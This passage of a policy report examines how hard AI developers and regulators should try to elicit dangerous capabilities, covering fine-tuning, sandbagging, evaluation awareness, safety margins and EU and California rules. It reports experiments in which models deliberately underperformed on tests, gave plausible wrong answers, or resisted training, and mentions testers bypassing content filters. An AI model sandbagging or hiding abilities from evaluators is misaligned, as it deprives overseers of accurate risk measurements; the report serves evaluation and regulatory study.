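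The outside evidence came from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On four of its tests, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues thank METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang for feedback but do not report their comments, so the paper contains no independent assessment of whether OpenAI had tried hard enough.

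OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models but did not advance the frontier, and this finding contributed to its decision to release the model. OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, so the comparison with other open models errs on the side of caution. Fine-tuning would probably have raised the other models' scores too, making gpt-oss look less exceptional. The comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below High. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases that each add little could still take open models past a dangerous level.

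The hacking result is the less convincing of the two. The model often failed because it wasted time on slow commands, or gave up early and guessed. Under METR's guidelines, a habit of giving up too soon would count as a spurious failure, but OpenAI regarded both problems as failures of general ability as an agent. It also acknowledged that its scaffold was simple and its training data limited. The study is good evidence that this particular training didn't help much with hacking, but weaker evidence about what a patient team with a better scaffold could have achieved.

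### When training reveals an ability and when it creates one

In the auditing games, the password raised Oak's score on hacking tasks by 13 percentage points, while training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. It is hard to tell whether the extra 22 or so points came from ability Oak already had but the password did not unlock, or from something Oak learned from the demonstration, which came from a stronger model. The 35-point figure may also be too high, because the testers trained for many rounds and kept the round with the best score on the evaluation itself.

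Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if a reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the ability itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional but can't include a French–English dictionary. This definition works for prompts but doesn't settle whether a model already had an ability that appears only after further training.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) suggests a criterion that also covers training. The criterion is whether the model could already produce the behaviour in practice, given finite attempts and search. Training elicits a capability if it makes such behaviour more frequent, and creates one if it lets the model produce behaviour it previously could not within those limits. Either kind of fine-tuning can elicit or create capabilities.

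For a common type of reinforcement learning, which penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, the ideal result has a simple form. For two possible answers a and b,

q(a)/q(b) = p(a)/p(b) × exp[(R(a) − R(b))/β],

where p is an answer's probability before training, q its probability afterwards, R its reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the model was right once in a thousand attempts, it will now be right about 96% of the time. If it was right once in a billion, it will still be right only about 0.002% of the time. Both models would almost certainly have failed a single attempt before training, so that failure does not reveal which of them is close to a dangerous ability.

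Experiments on mathematics fit this picture fairly well. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When the original model was given 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. But in the same study, continuing the training past an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, and the researchers think sustained training can add modest real improvements in reasoning.

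Supervised fine-tuning can go further if the demonstrations come from a better model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared a base model with a version trained on long reasoning records from DeepSeek-R1. The trained version consistently solved more problems, even when both models had many attempts. Reinforcement learning, in contrast, seemed limited by what the base model could already do. Other researchers dispute that limit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

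A tester without the budget for thousands of attempts can instead look at how many training examples the model needed. If three demonstrations take a model from failure to competence on a broad set of new tasks, the ability was probably there already, because three examples are too few to teach a subject. If it takes 50,000, the training probably taught the model much of what it now does. This is a useful first check. The password experiments mostly support it, and so does work on unlearning, which means training a model to forget dangerous knowledge. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) cites a finding that a few steps of fine-tuning brought back what unlearning was supposed to have removed.

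But the number of examples needed can mislead in both directions. The locked models needed hundreds to recover an ability they certainly had in multiple-choice questions. In the auditing games, a single demonstration took most models to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses. This was largely not hidden skill, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. The number also depends on how testers train the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* uses the speed of learning as a sign of hidden behaviour, and finds that the sign's reliability depends critically on how much of the model the training can change.

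Early gains can also come from learning the format. A model that knows the answers but writes them in the wrong place may improve sharply after two examples, while a model that knows nothing improves at first for the same reason and then stops. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, include this among their reasons for measuring information in place of counting examples. Their measure takes each training example in turn and asks how surprising the right answer was to the model just before it trained on that example. It then subtracts how surprising a new example is to the finished model, and adds up the differences:

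EDL = Σ [ℓ(i) − L],

where EDL stands for excess description length, ℓ(i) is the surprise at example i, in bits, and L is the finished model's average surprise on new examples.

Suppose a model starts by guessing at questions with four options, a loss of 2 bits per question, and finishes at 0.5 bits after training on 1,000 questions. If the first example closed the whole gap, the total is 1.5 bits. If the gap closed steadily over the 1,000 questions, the total is about 750 bits, and the training put far more information into the model. The starting and final scores are the same in both cases. Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and toy models, and the result depends on the training method, so it does not yet give regulators a usable cut-off.

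If an actor who might misuse a model can fine-tune it, a regulator often doesn't need to know whether the training revealed a dangerous ability or created it. The regulator does need to know how much data, skill and money the training took, and whether the actor has them. The distinction matters most when the concern is harm the model might do on its own initiative. In that case, an ability the model has but does not show is a present danger, while one it would gain only through further training is not.

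### What a helpful-only model misses

Using a helpful-only model takes testers less work than fine-tuning, because the developer makes it once and testers can use it for many tests. It addresses open refusals, which are sometimes most of the problem. In OpenAI's biology study, most of the improvement came from ending refusals and from the browsing tool. A tester with a helpful-only model and a well-integrated browser might have achieved much of that improvement without fine-tuning the model on biology.

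In the auditing games, the models Cedar and Oak gave plausible wrong answers instead of refusing, and training against refusals did not change those answers. Taylor and colleagues also raise the possibility that such training could itself cause hidden underperformance, if it stops the model from stating a refusal but leaves it doing the task badly.

| What lowers the score | Helpful-only model | Fine-tuning access |
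|---|---|---|
| Open refusals | Usually removes them | Can remove them, with extra work |
| Unfamiliar format or tools | Leaves the problem to prompts and scaffolds | Can teach the format |
| Underperformance across many tasks | May miss it | Removed it in tests, with a good demonstration |
| Underperformance on one kind of task | May miss it | Removed it only after training on that kind of task |
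| Knowledge the developer tried to erase | May not bring it back | Can often bring it back |
| Skills a thief could add by training | Gives no estimate | Gives an estimate, up to the tester's own data and budget |

Bad fine-tuning can lower a model's score, so a tester who reports only the fine-tuned result may understate the model's ability. Demonstrations from one model can also disrupt the way another has learned to reason. Testers therefore need the score from before training as well. If they have access to both a helpful-only version and fine-tuning, it makes sense to fine-tune the helpful-only version.

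Neither kind of access makes up for a poor scaffold or a small token budget.

### How much a failure proves if the model may be resisting

A model that can tell it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, could behave differently in the test. Jang and colleagues refer to studies in which frontier models could tell when researchers were evaluating them. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, so awareness alone doesn't make a low score false. But evaluators can no longer trust the score on the grounds that the model had no way of knowing when to hold back.

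If testers have used only prompts, a low score from a model that may be sandbagging is weak evidence of low capability, as Cedar's success against the blue team shows. Taylor and colleagues think the models of late 2025 probably could not reliably hide sandbagging without special training, but they decline to give strong assurances.

A low score after supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations of the same kind of task is much stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability than a low score without fine-tuning. A model that had the capability would have to keep underperforming while training pushed directly against it, and no model in the experiments with good demonstrations fully managed this. However, all of those models had simple, trained-in habits, so the experiments can't rule out more adaptive resistance in future.

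Reinforcement learning gives less assurance because it reinforces only successes the model produces. Jang and colleagues found that models trained to resist could keep their scores low during reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks, but supervised fine-tuning on benign examples quickly recovered the ability. A flat learning curve may therefore mean that the model can't do the task or that it isn't using its ability, so testers who see one should add demonstrations before they report a limit.

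Fine-tuning on demonstrations can work only while someone can supply good ones. For open-ended research, there may be no agreed example of good work. And when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people or models providing the demonstrations, training it to copy them may raise its score only to their level and leave the rest of its ability undiscovered.

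## How strong must elicitation be? Five standards a rule could set

A rule that tells developers only to test "adequately" leaves them to decide how hard to try. A regulator who wants to be more specific can choose from five standards, or combine several:

1. **Best possible:** testers bring out the most the model can do, by any method.
2. **State of the art:** testers use the best methods known at the time.
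3. **Matching misuse actors:** testers do at least as well as the people who might misuse the model.
4. **Matching expected use:** testers give the model the tools and software it will have in practice.
5. **Justified effort plus a safety margin:** testers choose their own level of effort, explain why it is enough, and allow for what they may have missed.

The choice of standard can determine what happens to a model. In the invented example of 40 hacking tasks, Team A's plain prompt might meet the third standard if casual amateurs were the only concern, but it would fail the second because much better methods are well known.

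### The best possible and the state of the art

The first standard would require testers to try every method, including fine-tuning, and continue until nothing raised the score. A regulator could never confirm that they had done so, because nobody knows a model's true limit. It could ask a second team to test the model, and a higher score would show that the first team had fallen short.

Testers can reasonably aim for the best possible result, but it would make a poor legal duty. AISI admitted in its early lessons that it was a long way from being able to claim it came close to what a well-motivated actor could achieve. If a government institute set up for this work could not meet the standard, most developers would probably break the rule as soon as it took effect. A developer could also breach the rule because someone else published a better scaffold a month after the test. METR set a more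 modest aim for its guidelines, a score that reflects what people could get from the model with a plausible amount of further work.

The second standard is the state of the art, which measures testers against the best methods anyone knows. The EU's voluntary 2025 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice, in the code, is what developers of the most advanced models currently accept among themselves as the best way to assess and reduce risk. If every developer used the same weak scaffold, it could count as best practice but would not be state of the art if a university had published a better one.

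A regulator can check this standard by comparing a developer's methods with current research. After AISI reported in March 2026 that some hacking tasks needed up to 50 million tokens, a developer that stopped at 10 million would have struggled to call its hacking tests state of the art. But this comparison only works if developers report their methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about one model each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several techniques. It lists none for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, although they may have used some without reporting them. OpenAI mentioned custom training, scaffolds and prompting in its GPT-5 report but did not specify which tests used each.

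A list of methods can also make an evaluation look more thorough than it was. A developer could list fine-tuning after a single careless run, so the regulator needs transcripts and results as well as the list. Developers also keep some of their best methods private, so outsiders may not know what the state of the art is.

### Matching the misuse actor

Under the third standard, testers describe a person or group who might misuse the model, then elicit its capabilities at least as well as that actor could. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this human-bounding elicitation. The red team's results set an upper limit on what the adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. To check that limit, a regulator mainly has to compare the red team's labour and skill with the adversary's. In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time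 contractors has more people than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled.

The regulator can't make that comparison if the developer hasn't said who the adversary is. Zhang's master's project, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), collected the descriptions of misuse actors in twelve developers' safety frameworks. Magic, which develops AI for programming, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other frameworks referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining those terms, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor.

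Such details can change the result a great deal. With the 2% chance per attempt in the earlier example, an actor who can make a hundred attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, but one who can make only five has about a 10% chance. Zhang proposes that developers describe each actor by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, and fix the description before testing, as medical researchers do when they register a trial in advance. That would stop a developer from choosing a weaker actor after seeing a worrying score.

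A test can also simulate a weak actor too faithfully. When the concern is an inexperienced user, AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between such users and AI systems. These prompts show realistically what novices do today, but once someone publishes a good scaffold, a novice can download it and use an expert's elicitation without having the expert's skill. Testers who want an upper limit on what a novice could do should therefore give the imagined novice everything freely available.

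### What a trial with 153 novices measured

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested real novices instead of simulating them. The study gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the ordinary internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that filter dangerous requests switched off.

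Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit. People with the models also tended to get further through the steps, even when they did not finish.

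The participants did their own prompting, which is the trial's strength as a test of this actor. They had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to one. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one task, and Hong and colleagues think novices may not know enough to recognise such mistakes. A benchmark with questions written by experts would miss these problems.

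The trial differed from a real attempt, and the differences could bias the result in either direction. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, so participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a lab, which would be a serious obstacle for most novices. But participants could not ask other people for help or study the tasks outside the sessions. A determined novice could do both, and could also spend months learning to prompt well, or use specialised software that does the prompting. The models date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

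A regulator could fairly use the trial as evidence about inexperienced people working alone with the models of summer 2025. The trial would not satisfy a rule that requires state-of-the-art elicitation, because the participants' elicitation fell far short of that. A "match a novice" rule also has to specify what the novice is trying to do, because the task can change the result. Zhang describes a March 2026 study by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities in which novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only internet search. That study tested biosecurity knowledge rather than laboratory work, so its result is compatible with the trial's.

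### Matching expected use

The fourth standard requires testers to reproduce the conditions in which people will normally use the model. If the developer plans to sell it inside a programming tool that can run commands and search the web, testers must let the model do both. This is the easiest standard for a regulator to check, because the regulator can compare the test set-up with the product's documentation. Under this standard, the higher of GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores would have been the one to use.

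Expected use should include use inside the company, since developers may run their models with more tools and fewer restrictions than customers get. Samwald and colleagues define "use" to cover use by the developer as well as by everyone else.

The standard is weak against misuse because criminals don't have to use a product as its maker intended. It is more relevant to harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, since expected use determines which systems the model can reach. But even with the right tools, the model may not show everything it can do with them.

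For that problem, Redwood Research describes a second kind of elicitation, called generalisation-bounding, which is meant to set an upper limit on what the model may do if something in deployment brings out dangerous behaviour that did not appear in the tests. Testers have no human adversary to imitate, so they build a substitute from the model itself, for example by fine-tuning a copy to do the dangerous task as well as it can, and treat the copy's performance as the limit. The limit is valid only if the training removes any tendency to hold back. In Oak's case, training did this only when the training tasks resembled the test.

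The third standard therefore suits misuse but is almost useless for risks from a model acting on its own. For those risks, a regulator needs state-of-the-art elicitation, including fine-tuning on tasks very similar to those in the test, combined with the tools the model is expected to have in use. A safety margin can help with both kinds of risk, but it is harder to set for a model acting on its own because there is little past evidence of how much ability models have hidden.

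### Justified effort and a safety margin

Under the fifth standard, testers decide when to stop and must defend the decision. They then add a safety margin to the measured score, to allow for anything they missed and for improvements after release. The developer passes only if the score plus the margin stays below the threshold:

S + e + m + (g × t) < L

Here S is the measured score and L is the threshold. The margin consists of e, an allowance for luck in the test; m, an allowance for missed elicitation; and g × t, where g is the expected monthly gain from better scaffolds and t is the number of months until the next test.

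In an invented case, a model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks, and the threshold is 50%. The allowances are:

- **Luck:** 8 points, which takes the score to about the top of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.
- **Missed elicitation:** 5 points, because second teams beat the developer's score by that much on earlier models.
- **Better scaffolds:** 2 points a month, because users of earlier models raised scores at about that rate without changing the weights.

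If the next test is six months away, the total is 30 + 8 + 5 + 12 = 55%, which is over the threshold even though the measured score was only 30%. If the next test is three months away, the total is 49% and the model just passes. The result holds for at most three and a half months. The developer can add the safeguards now, test more often, or do more elicitation to reduce the 5-point allowance, although more elicitation might also raise the measured score.

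This calculation is cautious in assuming that the testers both had bad luck and missed some elicitation, but it may be too optimistic in assuming that gains come steadily. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 25 points when it fixed two faults in the harness, which would use up the whole six-month margin at once. METR's improvements to GPT-4's scaffold in 2024, made in research intended to inform such margins, added only 8 points. A figure from one kind of test may be badly wrong for another.

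A regulator can check a margin against the developer's record. If users got more capability out of the developer's last three models than its margins allowed for, the next margin should be larger. Samwald and colleagues say a safety margin must account for the accuracy of similar past assessments, as well as under-elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that stop working, but they do not set a figure. A developer with no record would have little basis for choosing one, and could choose whatever number lets its model pass.

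### When a result should expire

The calculation gives a date by which to retest, but some events should bring the date forward. AISI suggests retesting after major changes to a system, such as new tools, a longer context window or a public interface for fine-tuning. It also suggests retesting after changes outside the developer's control, such as a new agent framework or a newly discovered way round the safeguards. A large fall in the price of computation should probably count too, because a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt might be too expensive for an amateur one year and affordable the next.

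The EU Code uses both dates and events. The developer must state in its report to the EU's AI Office the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. It must update the report if one of these conditions occurs, or for other reasons, such as serious incidents, more computation per task or materially better evaluation methods. If a change the developer makes to the model triggers an update, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

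For its most capable models, the developer must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, its tools and opportunities to act) have not changed. A developer might claim this exception because the model's weights are unchanged, even though people outside the company have found ways to get much more capability from it. The duty to update when evaluation methods improve should cover this case, but only if the developer or the AI Office notices the improvement.

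Retesting does not always require repeating every test. AISI's pilot approach has three tiers, starting with automated tests that take one to two weeks, including the report. If these produce a worrying result, AISI adds manual elicitation and then, if necessary, several weeks of expert work. The automated tests are useful for flagging a problem but much less useful for confirming that an earlier clean result still holds, because AISI has low confidence that they bring out a model's best performance.

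### "Declare and Justify" and the risk of paperwork

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose a law requiring developers to list every assumption behind their evaluations and explain why each one holds. For existing models, the main assumptions are that the testers have considered every serious route to harm, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones, and that elicitation was adequate. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough for testers to catch them. Developers would publish the list unless doing so would be dangerous, and outside experts would review it. The law could require developers to stop development if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or the experts found the justifications inadequate.

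Under this proposal, a developer that tests its model badly and gets a low score would have to stop, because it could not justify its claim that the elicitation was adequate. An ordinary threshold rule would let it go ahead.

Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way yet to justify a claim of full elicitation for autonomous abilities, so a regulator who applied the strict version of their test to that risk today might have to halt work on the most advanced models, whatever the models scored. Someone who thinks the risk is serious enough may accept that, but a regulator who wants development to continue would have to settle for a weaker assurance, such as state-of-the-art elicitation with a margin.

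A more practical objection is that a developer can hire people to write persuasive justifications more cheaply than it can improve its tests, and reviewers who see only documents may reward the writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) shows how this could happen. One of its criteria is whether a framework justifies its elicitation as a match for potential threat actors. It gave 75% to a policy that says testers' resources should reflect those of the relevant actors, while noting that the policy does not specify those resources or how much computation goes into fine-tuning. This is not a fault in the review's method, since it set out to grade written frameworks, but a regulator who relied on the same kind of reading would know little about the testing.

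The objection is a good reason to demand claims that someone can prove wrong. "Our red team exceeds the resources of relevant actors" is almost impossible to refute. A developer might instead claim, for example, that three people with $50,000 and two months could not raise this score above 40%, which another team could test. The developer would have to make the claim before seeing the results, and the regulator would have to test at least some claims itself or pay others to do so. Otherwise, the fifth standard would be the easiest of the five to meet on paper.

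### Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code, clause by clause

The EU Code combines all the standards except the first. Its elicitation rules, in Appendix 3.2, apply to the full risk assessment that a developer carries out before release and repeats after certain changes. Developers don't have to follow these rules when they run lighter tests at other times.

Samwald and colleagues define model elicitation as technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, so that testers can accurately measure the full range "that can likely be attained". The word "likely" makes this standard less demanding than one that requires the best possible elicitation.

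The opening clause requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Testers must also use techniques that are at least state of the art and that serve two purposes, the first of which is to minimise the risk of under-elicitation. The reference to state-of-the-art techniques probably limits this duty to methods that someone has already developed, although "minimise" on its own could mean trying everything.

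The second purpose is to minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. The Code explicitly counts detecting a test and underperforming as deception. The appendix's examples of suitable methods are fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding and tools. Since these are only examples, a developer could argue that it does not always have to fine-tune, but it would need a good argument because prompting alone has often failed to expose sandbagging in experiments.

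The appendix then sets two minimum requirements. The first is that testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the developer's risk scenarios. The developer writes those scenarios, and their number and detail must be "appropriate". The Code is much more specific about people who might steal a model. It describes an outside group without state backing as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and major existing attack infrastructure. A similar description of misuse actors would make the first requirement much easier to enforce.

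Testers must also at least match the model's expected use, for example by giving it equivalent scaffolds and tools. Expected use includes the products the developer is planning or considering. It also includes the ways people already use similar models, if the developer knows about those uses and cannot rule them out for its own model.

Because these are minimums, a developer whose scenarios involve only amateurs still has to use state-of-the-art elicitation. And if a well-funded group could do better than the published methods, following them would not be enough. One of the Code's recitals leaves some room for less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out the risk, but a low score after weak elicitation could hardly do that.

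To check this, the AI Office receives a report on how the developer elicited the model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If an avoidable fault spoiled one run in ten, five samples would include a spoiled run only about 41% of the time, while 30 samples would include one about 96% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and in most cases it probably should.

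### Four cases

How people can get hold of a model affects which standard is enough. It also affects whether a mistake is reversible.

| Case | What outsiders can change | Minimum elicitation for misuse | If the result proves too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, no fine-tuning | Prompts, scaffolds, number of attempts | Helpful-only version, strong scaffold, large budget | Developer can restrict or withdraw the model |
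| Public fine-tuning interface | Also the model's training, within the developer's limits | Also fine-tuning at least as good as a hostile customer's | Developer can close the interface |
| Open-weight model | Everything, for as long as copies exist | Fine-tuning by a team as strong as the best-equipped likely actor, with a large margin | No recall |
| Stolen weights | Everything, at first only for the thief | Fine-tuning by a team as strong as a group able to steal the model | No recall |

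With a closed model, testers can elicit as much as misusers could without fine-tuning, since outsiders can't train the model either. Testing a helpful-only version accounts for users who get past the model's refusals. These tests don't address sandbagging, so the developer still needs to fine-tune if the model might be hiding an ability that an unusual prompt could release. The safety margin can be fairly small because, as Redwood Research points out, a developer with secure servers can repeat the tests as scaffolds improve and respond if the results show greater risk.

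Once a developer opens a public fine-tuning interface, any earlier test done without fine-tuning is out of date. Testers should use the interface as a hostile customer would, including by trying to get harmful training data past any filters. They should also fine-tune without the filters, because a customer may get past them in a way the testers missed. An error in testing does less harm here than with open weights, because the developer can see what customers upload and can close the interface.

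With open weights, matching one actor is not enough unless that actor is the strongest who might plausibly misuse the model. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss took roughly this approach. But users can also build on each other's work for years. Redwood Research doubts that a developer can assemble a red team to stand in for the entire machine learning research community. Retesting can give governments and other developers a warning, but nobody can recall the weights. In the worked example, the model would pass for three and a half months and then fail, and the developer could do nothing about it. The margin for an open-weight model therefore has to cover its whole useful life, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate a margin for that long a period.

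A rule that covers stolen weights needs to describe a more capable actor than a novice with a chatbot, because someone who can break into a well-protected company has skills and probably money. Google DeepMind argues in its framework, as Zhang quotes it, that the low- and medium-resourced actors who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. That may justify a weaker elicitation standard for theft by novices, but only if the developer's security is as good as it claims and the thief keeps the model. If the thief publishes or sells the weights, less capable people get them too, and the developer faces the same problem as if it had released the model openly.

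## What laws and company safety frameworks require today

No binding law in the EU, California, New York or Illinois explicitly requires a developer to fine-tune a model before reporting its capabilities. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, but signing it is voluntary. The American state laws mostly require a large developer to publish its own safety framework and follow it, so how hard testers try to elicit a model's capabilities depends largely on what the company has promised.

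The table covers the main instruments that were in force or signed by early December 2026.

| Instrument | Binding on developers? | Capability tests? | Elicitation or fine-tuning? | Outside tester? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 92 | Yes | Yes, for models with "systemic risk" | Methods must reflect the state of the art; no mention of elicitation | Not routinely, but the Commission may test a model |
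| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the Act | Yes | At least state-of-the-art elicitation; fine-tuning is an example | Usually, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Indirectly, through the developer's own framework | No | No, but developers must disclose how far outsiders took part |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No duty to hire an auditor | No | No, but auditors seeking state designation must submit their methods | No |
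| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Indirectly, through the developer's own framework | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, mostly from January 2027 | Indirectly, through the developer's own framework | No | A yearly compliance auditor from 2028 |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | No | Up to 30 days of government access, by agreement | No public standard by the end of July 2026 | The government, if the developer agrees |
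| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Companies monitor their models' capabilities | No | An auditor or evaluator to assess the company's controls |

### The EU's duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously.

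The article does not specify how much elicitation is enough, which leaves room for dispute. A regulator could argue that Team A's test in the invented example, with a plain prompt and one attempt per task, no longer reflects the state of the art. A developer could answer that the article requires standardised protocols, and that spending weeks on a custom scaffold is the opposite. The regulator probably has the better argument, since a protocol can standardise how testers search for a model's best performance without fixing every prompt. METR's guidelines take roughly this approach.

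The Code supplies much of the missing detail. Until the EU adopts a formal technical standard, Article 55 lets developers rely on the Code to show that they comply. A developer that refuses to sign must still evaluate its models and show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. It does not commit to the Code's elicitation rules, so it has to justify the elicitation methods it uses instead.

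OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first signatories in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the elicitation rules. Meta declined to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the first list. The Act still applies to any of these companies that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, but the Commission cannot hold a non-signatory to the wording of Appendix 3.2.

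Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may do this when the information it requested is not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office can ask for access to the model through an interface or by other technical means, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

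This power matters for elicitation because a second team can show that the first test was weak. Suppose a signatory's report shows a low hacking score and describes a simple scaffold. The AI Office could dispute the method on paper, or it could have experts run the model with a better scaffold and a larger budget. If the model then scored 25 points higher, the developer would struggle to argue that its own test was state of the art. However, Article 92 does not require the Commission to test any model, and it sets no minimum standard for elicitation in the Commission's own tests. If the Commission's experts used methods little better than the developer's, a second low score would add very little assurance.

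### California's enforceable promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far third-party evaluators took part in them.

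The law therefore makes a company's promises enforceable but sets few requirements for what the company must promise. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to testing the public version of every model once on each of 40 hacking tasks. Team A's test would satisfy the framework, even though Team C's work would have shown that the same model was past the threshold. If the developer had committed to fine-tuning, Team A's test would have breached the framework.

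SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could violate this rule by publishing only Team A's result when it also had Team C's. But if it had never commissioned Team C's work, it would have nothing to conceal, so the rule does more to punish hiding a high score than to make developers run the tests that might produce one.

California's fines are small for companies of this size, at most $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. For a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because California can fine repeated violations separately and a public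 finding that a company broke its safety promises would also do damage. Still, a $1 million fine seems unlikely to persuade a company to spend several million dollars on better tests.

A vague framework is also harder to breach than a precise one. A company that writes that it "may consider" fine-tuning complies whether or not it fine-tunes. A company that commits to fine-tuning every model on demonstrations of each dangerous task takes on a legal risk that the first company avoids. SB 53 could therefore discourage the specific commitments that would make it useful, unless the state presses companies for detail.

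In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as an attempt to act before the evidence about AI risks is complete. The law lets companies design their own risk management, since they hold much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and what they learn can inform later laws. The report says that early design choices, including how detailed companies' frameworks should be, will shape California's approach for years. It also says that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

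How much detail California requires in frameworks will largely decide whether anyone can verify elicitation under SB 53. If a company can simply promise "appropriate elicitation", an official reading the resulting summary will have nothing to compare it with. If frameworks have to state the token budget, the number of attempts, whether testers use a helpful-only model and when they fine-tune, the official can at least check whether the company did what it said. Even then, the state would need someone able to judge whether the promised effort was enough, which is one reason the evaluation ecosystem matters.

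Policy groups disagree about whether transparency requirements are a sufficient foundation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, enforcement might reach only fairly egregious cases. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The evidence on token budgets gives some support to the second view. A law that fixed the budget for hacking tests at 10 million tokens would have been out of date once AISI found tasks that models solved only with larger budgets, of up to 50 million. But a duty to report the budget would have remained current and shown readers which tests had stopped too early.

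### California's designated auditors

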